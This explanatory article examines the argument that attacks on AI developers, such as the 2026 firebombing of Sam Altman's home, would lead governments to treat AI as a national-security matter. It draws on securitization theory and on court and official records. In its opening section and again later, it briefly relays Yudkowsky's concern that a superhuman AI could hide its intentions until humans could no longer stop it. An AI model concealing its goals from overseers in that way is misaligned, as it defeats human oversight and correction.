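# How attacks on AI developers could make AI a national-security matter

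## What the argument claims

Some opponents of violence against AI companies argue that such attacks would lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, and that this would make AI more dangerous. They expect that developers would work in greater secrecy, the state would protect them or take them over, the authorities would suppress peaceful campaigning about AI, and companies and countries would race harder to build more powerful systems. Attacks would lead to these results through securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

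The argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*).

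The fear is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Engineers make a modern AI model by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that techniques that control a weaker system may fail on one much smarter than its makers. Engineers normally discover such failures by trial and error, he says, but they might get no second trial with a superhuman system, because it could hide its intentions until people were no longer able to stop it. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more formal version in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which reasons from four premises to the conclusion that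 AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two of the premises are that AI capable of this is practically possible by then, and that incentives and failures of coordination mean somebody will build it.

Many people reject this conclusion. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that the central thesis of the book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is unproven and depends on three open questions. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still accept most of the argument about securitization, including that an attack would bring secrecy and repression. Only the last step, that those measures would make AI more dangerous, assumes that AI is dangerous to begin with.

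People who fear extinction from AI often hear that if they meant it, they would be attacking AI companies. The securitization argument is one of their replies. Its shortest explicit form is a single sentence in *You can't trust violence*, an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong after the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The essay warns that terrorism would give governments a justification for crackdowns on dissent and "lead to AI being securitized", which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

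A much fuller version had gone up on the same forum in September 2025, more than six months before the attack, so its claims about the state's response are predictions made in advance. The author gives more than a dozen reasons why violence would backfire. Four of them bear directly on securitization:

- **Democratic bypass.** Violence would turn AI safety from a policy debate into a security threat. Decisions would move from open forums to classified settings that defense agencies dominate, and officials afraid for their own safety would weigh the risks of AI less rationally.
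- **Fear-driven acceleration.** Leaders who face credible threats to their lives would think in shorter time spans. They would deploy their systems sooner, hoping to reach safety through technological superiority.
- **Infrastructure for repression.** The state would gain a justification for broad surveillance and the seizure of assets. Payment processors, web hosts and venues would refuse to deal with AI safety organizations, which would lose their funds and their means of reaching the public.
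- **Loss of transparency.** Developers would cite security as a reason to classify research, cancel outside audits and end protections for whistleblowers. Employees who raised concerns could face criminal liability as well as damage to their careers.

The post also predicts that China's government, which tolerates no violence by non-state groups, would probably break off contact with any movement linked to such violence, removing what may be the only route to an international agreement.

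All of this is conjecture, and the author marks most of it with "likely" or "would probably". The post cites no historical case to support any of the four mechanisms. One commenter objected that a violent faction would separate itself from the mainstream, as radical environmental groups have done, and thought those groups had not affected mainstream climate activism much. Another pointed out that people who favor violence will not publicly correct an argument against it, so its errors may spread unchallenged. The author accepted this point and admitted leaving out the best case for the other side because they feared readers would take it out of context.

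### The argument as a chain

Stated as a sequence, the argument has five links:

1. Someone attacks a frontier developer, its staff or its property.
2. Officials describe what has happened as a security threat.
3. The people whose consent matters accept that description.
4. Measures follow that ordinary rules would not have allowed.
5. Those measures raise the risk from AI.

The first link needs an attack that people can connect to AI, because officials have little basis for treating an attack as an AI issue if its motive is unknown. The connection isn't always clear. In the same week as the attack on Altman's home, somebody attacked the house of a local councilman who had supported building a data center, and *You can't trust violence* leaves open whether AI had anything to do with it.

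The second link in the argument depends largely on what officials call a threat. They can treat an attack as a crime by one person, in which case the police investigate and a court tries the suspect under existing laws. They can treat it as a sign of an extremist movement, which puts lawful campaigners at risk but does not change how the state treats AI itself. Or they can present AI development as vital to the nation's safety, so that the state must guard it. The prediction about repression depends on the second description, and the predictions about secrecy and state control depend on the third, so evidence for one gives little support to the other. It also matters who offers the description, because a company can promote one but cannot classify documents or open a criminal investigation. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs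 officer, blamed the attack on Altman's home on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

Acceptance, the third link, means different things for different measures. An agency head may be able to restrict information without asking anyone outside the government, but a new criminal statute needs a majority of legislators and may later have to survive a court challenge. Forceful statements from officials therefore prove little by themselves. If legislators ignore them and judges dismiss the charges that rest on them, the chain breaks at this link.

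The fourth link holds only if the measures go beyond routine precautions and result from the second and third links. A company that hires more guards after an attack is taking a routine precaution. The same harm can also occur without the middle links. If a payment processor drops an AI safety group because it fears bad publicity, and no official has spoken of security, securitization did not cause the group's loss.

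The fifth link gets the least attention from proponents of the argument, though it determines whether the whole chain counts as a warning about AI risk. Secrecy would hide safety failures from outside experts, but it could also keep a developer's methods from rivals and so slow the race that proponents expect to speed up. State control might reduce both outside scrutiny and the number of competitors. Security measures need not be bad from the viewpoint of someone who fears extinction. Yudkowsky himself proposes a treaty that would gather the specialized chips for large AI models into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, with military force as the last resort against a country that defied it. Few policies would treat AI more thoroughly as a security threat. But the treaty would have governments protect the public from advanced AI, whereas an attack would give them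 reason to protect AI developers from their opponents. The argument holds only if attacks lead to this second kind of protection, and it is stronger if that protection also makes the treaty harder to achieve.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, to take a made-up figure, each of the last four links had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the previous one held, an attack would lead to a higher risk from AI in about 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

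### How it differs from other arguments against violence

Most condemnations of violence against AI developers do not depend on a forecast of what governments will do. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a Substack essay, gives three separate reasons to condemn it: violence is wrong in itself, it breaks the agreement by which a society settles disputes with words, and it fails in practice, largely because people punish those who break that agreement. A commenter in an earlier LessWrong thread, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, made the related point that private violence marks those who use it as enemies of everyone who cooperates. The essay's first two reasons would hold even if an attack achieved its aim and the state did not respond. The third is closer to the securitization argument, but it concerns the attackers' cause, which may lose sympathy without any change in how the state handles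 AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Taking political violence seriously*, combined several of these reasons when he condemned the attacks as immoral and illegal and added that they would not work.

Yudkowsky argues that violence cannot stop AI, largely because the people and companies developing it are replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company's laboratory, he writes, its owners would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If a government ruined one developer, others would buy the chips it had meant to buy. If one researcher didn't make the next discovery, a colleague would make it a few months later. Partial successes don't add up either. Preventing one coal plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people whom a superintelligence would kill. In his view, everyone would still die,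 slightly later. Only a law that applies everywhere could prevent that, and private violence cannot create one. He adds that attacks harm the movement against extinction, but his main conclusion would hold even if governments never reacted to them.

The securitization argument claims that an attack leaves the world in more danger than before, which is a stronger claim than that attacks are useless because developers are easy to replace. It depends on how governments respond. Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. For example, if developers were easy to replace but officials treated every attack as an ordinary crime, violence would be useless without causing this further harm. *Taking political violence seriously* objects that the usual replies address only individual acts and ignore coordinated campaigns. This objection has some force against an argument about replacing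 one executive or one company. But the securitization argument, if sound, should get stronger as a campaign grows, because a government has more reason to use exceptional powers against a sustained threat than against one offender.

### Measuring the difference an attack makes

Because the argument is a prediction about causes, it is not enough to show that governments adopted harsh measures after an attack. They might have adopted them anyway. The relevant quantity is the marginal effect, the difference an attack makes to the chance of a measure:

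marginal effect = P(measure | attack) − P(measure | no attack)

The first term is the probability of the measure given an attack, and the second is its probability in the same world without one. For example, a law that places much of the research at frontier developers under government secrecy might have a 70 percent chance of passing after an attack and a 60 percent chance without one. These numbers, like all those that follow, are invented. The marginal effect is 10 percentage points. If attacks never prevent such laws, then in six out of every seven cases where the law passes after an attack (60 divided by 70), it would have passed anyway, though an observer might attribute it to the attack.

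The passage of the law after an attack would be weak evidence for the argument, because the law was likely to pass anyway. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an attack raises the chance of the law from 60 to 70 percent or leaves it at 60. If the law passes after an attack, the observer's confidence that the attack raised its chance should increase from 50 percent to only about 54 percent (0.70 divided by the sum of 0.70 and 0.60). The adoption of a measure that almost nobody expected would be much stronger evidence. If the observer thought it equally likely that an attack raises the measure's chance from 5 to 15 percent or leaves it at 5, the possible effect would again be 10 points, but the measure's adoption after an attack would increase the observer's confidence in that effect from 50 to 75 percent.

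This matters for AI because governments already saw it as a security concern before the attack on Altman's home. By February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, a dispute the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* covered at the time. The long LessWrong post lists the perception that AI is necessary for national security as one reason violence would not stop its development. This supports the post's argument that violence is futile, but it also raises the second term in the formula and so leaves less for an attack to add.

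Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack, so any estimate of the second term must rely on indirect evidence, such as plans officials had already announced, the course of policy before the attack, or how governments acted in similar countries that had no attack. Comparing periods with and without attacks can mislead, because both attacks and new security measures become more likely as AI grows more powerful and prominent. An attack may also make an inevitable law pass two years earlier, which the formula captures only if the measure includes a deadline, such as "a secrecy law by the end of 2027".

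How much an attack adds to the danger depends on both the marginal effect and how much the measure itself changes the danger. If the secrecy law would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and an attack makes the law 10 points more likely, the attack adds 0.2 points through that law. The LessWrong post argues that even for someone already 98 percent sure of extinction, a rise to 99 percent would be a catastrophic loss. By that reasoning, even a slight increase is reason enough to fear an attack, provided that the measures it brings do increase the danger.

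## How an issue becomes a security matter

Scholars in Copenhagen, who became known as the Copenhagen School, began to develop the theory of securitization in the late 1980s. Ole Wæver asked in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) what officials do when they call a problem a security problem. Earlier writers had mostly treated security as a condition that a state has or lacks, and assumed that more of it is better.

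Wæver borrows the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is a statement that performs an action, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver argues that when a representative of the state calls a development a matter of security, the official claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The justification is that the state can do nothing else if it doesn't survive, so the threat must take priority over all other business and over the usual rules. On this view, a danger, real or imaginary, becomes a security matter only when someone with authority treats it as one.

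Wæver's main example, Eastern Europe during the Cold War, resembles the argument about attacks on AI developers. The Communist governments there equated order with their own survival. Reformers had to keep their demands modest enough that the leadership could not declare a threat to security and use it as a pretext to act against them. West German advocates of détente similarly reasoned that removing some of the threats to those governments would also remove some of the excuses for acting against reformers.

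The same essay gives a reason to doubt the argument. Wæver compares pressing for fundamental change against a ruling elite to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time. If officials can declare a threat whenever they like, they don't need an attack, and one may add little. A pretext matters only if declaring a threat has a downside for officials and the pretext reduces it. Wæver does think there is a downside, because an official who invokes security stakes the state's authority on the outcome and may lose it. He argues that the Eastern European regimes collapsed in 1989 because nobody in their leadership was still willing to issue the call to order.

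### The standard version

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). A securitizing actor claims that something of value, the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The claim by itself is a securitizing move. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) lists the book's three steps to a successful securitization: someone identifies an existential threat, emergency action follows, and the actor's relations with others change because it has broken free of rules that would otherwise bind it. A threat counts as existential if failing to deal with it would make everything else irrelevant.

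A securitizing move succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, quotes the book's rule that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Facilitating conditions are circumstances that make acceptance more likely. They include the history that people associate with a threat, so a warning about foreign tanks needs less explanation than a warning about software. The speaker's position also matters. Taureck notes that anyone can make a securitizing move in principle, but in practice success depends largely on power.

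The theory places issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how they move along it over time. The state leaves non-politicized issues alone, while politicized issues are subject to public debate and government policy. In a politicized dispute over data center noise, for example, residents complain, companies lobby, a council decides, and the loser can sue. The issue would become securitized if an official persuaded legislators that opposition to data centers endangered the country's survival, and they took away the residents' right to sue. If the legislators refused, the attempt to securitize the issue would fail. An introduction on the website E-International Relations suggests asking of any such claim whose security is at stake, what threatens it, and who is to provide it.

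### Who has to agree

The 1998 book treats the audience as decisive but hardly describes it, and Wæver has since accepted that the concept needs a better definition. An official usually addresses several audiences at once. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for the one that can empower someone to act. They also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, using Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as their example. Tony Blair, the prime minister, did not win over the public, but winning the vote in Parliament was enough. An attack on an AI company could similarly lead to new powers without changing what the public thinks about AI. Even if an attack horrifies the public, agencies gain no new powers until legislators or senior officials grant them.

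Thierry Balzacq's other main revision concerns context. In the original account, declaring an issue a security matter changes the situation by itself. Balzacq argues that the situation also determines what a declaration can achieve, because it gives some speakers authority and denies it to others. Curley and Herington compared the responses to bird flu in Vietnam and Indonesia. Vietnam's centralized state carried the government's warnings to the public with little resistance, while Indonesia's decentralized administration repeatedly frustrated similar efforts by the elite in Jakarta. By this reasoning, a country whose courts, regions and parties can block one another should see more failed attempts to make AI a security matter after an attack than a centralized one. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covers only two countries, and their governments also had different motives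 for raising the alarm.

### Security without speeches

Didier Bigo, a leading figure in what some call the Paris School, studies the daily work of agencies. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers manage threats, and they tend to extend their methods to new problems. In Bigo's account, they have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so officials treat them all as security problems at the expense of other views, such as seeing migration as a matter of inequality. This can happen without a minister declaring an emergency. Basaran found that some policies that look exceptional, such as waiting zones inside airports, often rest on ordinary laws.

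An attack on an AI developer might lead a police intelligence unit to add AI protest groups to its existing database of violent extremists, without a speech or a legislative vote. Under the 1998 definition, this would hardly make the groups a security matter, because the unit would have broken no rules and asked no audience for consent, but for Bigo they would already have become one.

Scholars disagree about whether securitization requires extraordinary measures. Cybersecurity is a useful comparison for AI because private companies protect much of the infrastructure at risk. Bendrath, Eriksson and Giacomello found many securitizing moves about computer networks in the United States during the 1990s, but few calls for extraordinary measures before 2001. The September 11 attacks strengthened the tendency to describe the danger as cyberterrorism rather than conflict between states. Extraordinary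 measures were still rare when Balzacq and colleagues reviewed this research. Dunn Cavelty calls the American case a failed securitization because the countermeasures relied on ordinary risk management, which she attributes to the role of private companies. In a study of Sweden, by contrast, Eriksson considered securitization successful if an issue merely reached the political agenda.

The American case suggests that a shock can change how officials talk about a technology far more than what they do about it. It is only one case, and the attack wasn't aimed at the technology or the companies that ran it. But it also shows that whether attacks "securitize" AI depends heavily on how securitization is defined. If every new police routine counts, the prediction that they will is almost certain to come true and tells us little. Under a definition that requires suspending ordinary law, a government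 could put every AI campaigner under surveillance without confirming the prediction. It makes sense to record what each measure does and, separately, whether ordinary rules would have allowed it.

### When securitization is justified, and how it ends

Taureck insists that the theory is a tool for tracing what people do with the language of security, and that it cannot show whether a given securitization is good or bad. Wæver nevertheless generally regards securitization as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics. He favors desecuritization, the return of an issue to the ordinary public sphere, but allows that an analyst may occasionally have to support securitization to prevent something worse.

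Rita Floyd judges individual cases of securitization by their consequences, an approach she has applied to environmental security in the United States under the Clinton and Bush administrations. In later work she proposed three conditions for a just securitization: the threat to survival must be real, the referent object must deserve protection because it serves human well-being, and the response must be sincere and in proportion to the threat. For attacks on AI developers, these conditions could easily justify armed protection for employees in danger, but would not justify surveillance of peaceful critics. Whether a developer's lead over its rivals deserves protection is harder to settle, because people who think the developer's work endangers humanity will deny that the lead serves human well-being.

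Research on disease shows why treating an issue as a security matter often has mixed consequences. Elbe found that doing so with HIV/AIDS brought attention and money, but could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. AI safety campaigners who want governments to treat advanced AI as a security threat face a similar choice. Wæver objected to the same strategy in environmental politics, partly because the language of security evokes threat and defense and gives the state an important role in the response. He also suggested that people disagreed about the strategy partly because security traditionally assumes an opponent trying to impose its will, while environmental threats, as Buzan had pointed out, are generally unintentional.

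An attack on an AI laboratory could be easier to securitize than the danger that provoked it, because the attacker has a hostile will and so fits a familiar idea of an enemy. An AI system that causes a disaster through a design error has no hostile will in the usual sense. A superhuman system that hid its intentions from people, as Yudkowsky fears, would also fit the idea of an enemy, but it doesn't exist yet. Similarly, Wæver and his colleagues observed that attempts to securitize the environment usually led only to ordinary political attention, because most of the threats seemed too distant.

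Floyd distinguishes desecuritization that returns an issue to open political debate from desecuritization that removes it from politics altogether. Campaigners for AI oversight would gain from the first and probably lose from the second. Officials also cannot always reverse securitization. Karyotis and Patrikios found that in Greece, politicians' softer language on immigration had little effect on the attitudes of religious citizens who heard more of the Orthodox Church's hostile message. An official who regretted having linked AI critics to terrorism might similarly find that police forces, companies or newspapers continued to make the link.

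### Three things an attack could securitize

People who say that an attack would "securitize AI" may mean that officials would treat AI as a strategic asset, the developers as something to protect, or the critics of AI as a threat. Each outcome requires a different claim and the consent of different people.

| What becomes a security matter | Referent object | Supposed threat | Audience whose consent counts most | Measures that might follow |
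|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a strategic asset | The state's military and economic position | Rival states | Heads of government, security agencies, legislators | Secret research, limits on foreign staff, state direction of developers |
| Developers as something to protect | Their staff, buildings and models | Attackers and spies | Legislators, police chiefs, the developers themselves | Protected sites, special offenses, exemptions from disclosure |
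| Critics as a threat | Public order and the safety of officials or developers | Campaigners whom officials describe as extremists | Police and intelligence agencies, judges, legislators | Surveillance of lawful groups, bans, seizure of funds |

A state can treat AI as a strategic asset without violence inside its borders. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad range of human-level abilities), counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful securitization that rivalry between states made possible. A state can also protect developers without changing its view of AI. It might post guards at their offices and make breaking into them a special offense, while still allowing researchers to publish and protesters to march outside.

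A government can treat critics as a security threat even when no strategic industry is at stake. Juha Vuori has studied how Chinese Communist Party leaders presented Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, as a threat to their vision of the state and society. Similarly, a government that saw AI as ordinary commerce could still treat a militant campaign against AI as terrorism, and then extend its counterterrorism measures to lawful groups.

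The three outcomes can reinforce one another. Once officials believe that the nation's survival depends on a company, they can more easily describe someone who attacks or even criticizes it as a helper of foreign rivals. An attack shows that developers are vulnerable and that at least one opponent of AI is dangerous, but it shows nothing new about AI's military value. It therefore gives the least direct support to the strategic-asset claim, on which the predictions about secrecy, state control and racing mainly depend.

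*High vs. Low AGI* offers reasons to expect that claim to spread anyway. The paper predicts that securitization will succeed in some areas of AI and fail in others, and that it is easier where people have no direct experience that could contradict an abstract warning. It gives three conditions that favor success: AI moves closer to a decisive military advantage, states channel advanced development into classified programs, and strategic competition prepares audiences to accept security arguments. None of these conditions requires an attack, so all three also raise the chance of securitization in the comparison scenario without one. Opponents of violence usually expect securitization to produce secrecy, but secrecy from classified programs can also come first and make a security claim harder for outsiders to dispute.

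AI can also be presented as the threat itself. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats warnings about existential and systemic risk from AI as securitizing moves. It starts from the observation that rhetoric in the three places has converged while their governance of AI has fragmented. According to the study, securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but gives limited insight into what a particular government then does about it, so the study examines each system's administrative rules and habits. If the study is right, similar statements after an attack could lead to quite different measures in Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

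Some writers on AI use "securitisation" more broadly than this academic sense allows. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht applies it to any shift of control over AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment, whether or not anyone has declared an existential threat.

### A statement worked through

Suppose that the day after an attack on a frontier developer, the attorney general of the United States made this invented statement:

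> The country that leads in AI will decide whether we remain free. Last night extremists attacked one of the companies that keep us in the lead. I am asking Congress to make these laboratories protected national-security sites, and I have told the FBI to find the networks that encourage such attacks.

The attorney general is the securitizing actor and speaks from a strong position, but cannot pass a law. The opening sentence presents AI as a strategic asset. Its referent object is the nation's freedom, and the threat is an unnamed rival country. This threat meets the 1998 book's test for an existential threat, since a country that lost its freedom could no longer settle its other affairs in its own way. But the attorney general doesn't use this claim to ask for anything, so it remains rhetoric until someone proposes a measure.

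The request for protected sites concerns the developers and needs approval from Congress. The order to the FBI concerns the critics and needs no vote, but agents have to carry it out, and judges may later have to approve warrants or hear challenges. The order's reach depends on how "networks that encourage such attacks" is interpreted. The phrase could cover only accomplices who helped the attacker, or everyone who has publicly said that AI might cause human extinction.

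What would count as success or failure differs for each part of the statement:

- **AI as a strategic asset.** The claim succeeds if the government restricts publication, hiring or ownership at frontier developers in ways that ordinary rules would not have allowed, and defends this as necessary to keep the lead. It fails if officials repeat the claim in speeches while policy stays on its earlier course.
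- **Developers as something to protect.** The claim succeeds if Congress grants the sites a status that companies in similar physical danger do not have. It fails if the bill dies, or if Congress merely pays for more guards under an existing program.
- **Critics as a threat.** The claim succeeds if agents use exceptional powers against groups with no link to the attack, and the courts let them. It fails if the FBI confines itself to the attacker and any accomplices, or if judges stop it from going further.

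The prediction about state protection could come true without the prediction about repression, for example if Congress protected the laboratories but a judge blocked the surveillance. A long prison sentence for the attacker would confirm neither prediction, because ordinary criminal law already provides for such sentences.

Even successful securitization would be weak evidence that the attack itself made a difference if, for example, the protected-site bill had already circulated for a year. If security agents quietly widened an existing watch list, that would count as securitization under Bigo's account, even though it met none of the criteria above.

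### From interpretation to prediction

Scholars can use the theory to classify the results of such a statement, but not to estimate how likely an official is to make it or an audience to accept it. Matt McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), criticized the theory for concentrating on the speech of dominant actors and on the moment when they intervene. That focus leaves out much of what a forecaster would need, such as why those actors spoke and what had prepared their listeners to agree. Some of the theory's defenders do not want to use it to explain such things. Vuori argues that scholars can take context seriously while analyzing speech acts, and need not turn the theory into an account of social causes.

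*Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2021) reviewed 171 papers from 15 major journals and found that the field had developed its theory richly but had not put matching effort into the rest of its research. Balzacq and colleagues report that the literature has concentrated on successful cases. This bias makes the theory a poor guide to how often attempts to make an issue a security matter fail.

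To use the theory for prediction, one can divide the path from an attack to a measure into probabilities:

P(measure through securitization) = P(move) × P(acceptance | move) × P(measure | acceptance)

Here P(move) is the chance that officials make a securitizing move, P(acceptance | move) is the chance that the relevant audience accepts it, and P(measure | acceptance) is the chance that the measure then follows. The forecaster has to estimate all three both with and without the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack raises the chance of a move from 30 to 60 percent, while acceptance has a 20 percent chance and the measure a 50 percent chance in either case. The overall probability of the measure then rises from 3 to 6 percent, which is still unlikely. If the attack also raised the chance of acceptance to 40 percent, the overall probability would be 12 percent.

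These estimates must account for officials' incentives, which the theory does not explain. A minister who already wants control over AI companies may welcome a pretext, while one who fears frightening investors may prefer to call the attack an isolated crime. Developers might want state protection without the restrictions that could come with it, and their lobbying could affect what legislators accept.

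A forecast also needs to measure an audience's acceptance of a threat separately from the policy change that acceptance is expected to cause. Some scholars treat the policy change itself as the sign of acceptance. That is reasonable for describing a past case but circular in a forecast, because if a new law is the only evidence of acceptance, then acceptance leads to new laws by definition. Better evidence would be votes on earlier drafts, court rulings and what legislators say before they decide.

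A forecaster needs cases chosen without regard to how they ended. The sample should include attacks after which legislators rejected the government's claims and attacks after which officials never mentioned security. A sample of only famous crackdowns would make it seem that attacks usually lead to crackdowns, even if they rarely do.

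## The official response to the attacks of 2026

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026, four days apart, gave officials an occasion to treat opposition to AI as a security threat. On April 6 someone shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier a city commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data center in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but residents objected to its pollution and use of water and electricity. Prosecutors allege that on April 10 a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and less than an hour later threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Neither attack injured anyone.

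Only the attack on Altman clearly fits the first link of the chain. The note in Indianapolis ties the shooting to data centers, but people object to data centers for many reasons besides AI, and Gibson's connection with the industry was one local building project. A later gunfire incident at Altman's home reveals little about how officials treat violence over AI unless the motive concerned AI. An October analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted only the attacks of April 6 and April 10, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

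### The prosecution

Prosecutors responded to the attack on Altman with charges under existing criminal law. On April 13 the federal government charged Moreno-Gama with attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.) San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him in state court with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other offenses. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

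In a press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that police found Moreno-Gama with a document in which he called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join his movement. The document is important evidence of his motive, and its appeal for followers makes it easier for officials to describe one man's alleged crime as part of something larger.

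Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, disputes that account. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and she attributes his actions to a mental health crisis. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and Exame reports that he also pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges.

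On July 8, after Moreno-Gama asked for more time, a state judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. At that hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defense was not pursuing diversion for now, and that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. In late October Exame still described him as the accused.

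The court held Moreno-Gama without bail, granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation and gave the defense more time to prepare. A court might have done the same after a similar attack on the head of a bank.

### "Domestic terrorism"

Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose office filed the federal case, used the strongest official language. He wrote that if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to influence public policy or put pressure on officials, "we will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". He added that the investigation was only beginning.

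At least two news outlets left out the condition. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an AP story, quotes Missakian as saying "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", with no "if" before it. The rest of the quotation differs slightly from the press release, so the reporter may have taken it from Missakian's spoken remarks that day. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* went further and described the attack as one that federal authorities "are labeling an act of domestic terrorism", although Missakian's written statement had given only the condition for using that label.

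Federal law defines domestic terrorism in section 2331(5) of Title 18 of the US Code. The definition has three parts, and an act must meet all of them:

- It must be dangerous to human life and break federal or state criminal law.
- It must appear to be intended "to intimidate or coerce a civilian population", "to influence the policy of a government by intimidation or coercion", or "to affect the conduct of a government by mass destruction, assassination, or kidnapping".
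- It must occur primarily within the territory of the United States.

Congress attached no penalty to this definition, so federal prosecutors cannot charge anyone with "domestic terrorism" itself and must charge some other offense, as they did here. The label still has practical effects. In a domestic terrorism investigation, for example, a federal magistrate can issue search warrants for places outside the magistrate's own district. The sentencing guidelines also call for much longer terms for a "federal crime of terrorism", a separate category that covers only listed offenses meant to influence a government's conduct or retaliate for it.

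Whether the attack on Altman fits the definition depends on the second part. The alleged document threatened executives and investors. If its author wanted to frighten companies into stopping their work, without trying to influence any government, the attack would not meet Missakian's condition, which covers only public policy and officials. The statute also covers intimidation of a civilian population. A prosecutor might argue that everyone who works in AI is such a population, while the defense could reply that a list of named executives is not. Evidence of psychosis would make intent even harder to determine.

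The Indianapolis shooting is a more natural fit. Its target held public office and had backed a project that needed the city's approval, and the note was a political demand. But police had not arrested anyone when Exame published its article, so prosecutors had no one to charge.

In securitization theory, Missakian's statement counts as at most a conditional securitizing move. Some people will still have read that the government had already declared the attack terrorism. That could affect how people see critics of AI, but it cannot change the charges. To get a longer sentence on the ground of terrorism, prosecutors would have to persuade a judge that the motive met the legal requirement.

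### What officials said needed protection

Most of the other official statements described a crime against particular people. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said, "Violence cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement", whether about politics or technology. Jenkins called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman’s life", according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026).

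Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, came closest to presenting AI developers as something the nation must protect. He said the FBI would act against anyone who threatened "our nation’s innovation leaders" or the companies behind the country's economic growth. But he treated the companies as especially valuable for economic reasons, and promised only "the full force of law enforcement" in their defense. No official quoted in the press release said the attack had endangered national security or America's lead over rival countries. The officials' statements announcing the charges therefore don't support the prediction that an attack would make AI a strategic asset.

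Officials did make the strategic claim elsewhere, when the Department of Justice argued that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is "vital" to national security efforts (Abrams, 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*). Abrams regards this as part of a dangerous turn toward treating the whole subject as a security matter, but allows that the claim may well be true because the government now uses AI in military operations and cybersecurity, a reason that does not depend on the attacks.

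In December 2025, four months before the attacks, President Donald Trump also cited national and economic security to justify an order against state regulation of AI. In May 2026, a month after the attacks, he backed out of an executive order on access to frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the order would have set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government their models up to 90 days before wider release. His decision suggests that the government was not looking to use the attacks as an excuse to extend its control over developers, but one abandoned order is weak evidence.

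### The "anti-tech extremism" documents

The better evidence that officials treat critics of AI as a threat comes from documents they did not mean to publish. On May 26, 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of such documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local law enforcement agencies pool and analyze intelligence. Congress and the states set up most of today's fusion centers after September 11, 2001, so they were already in place when people began to protest against AI.

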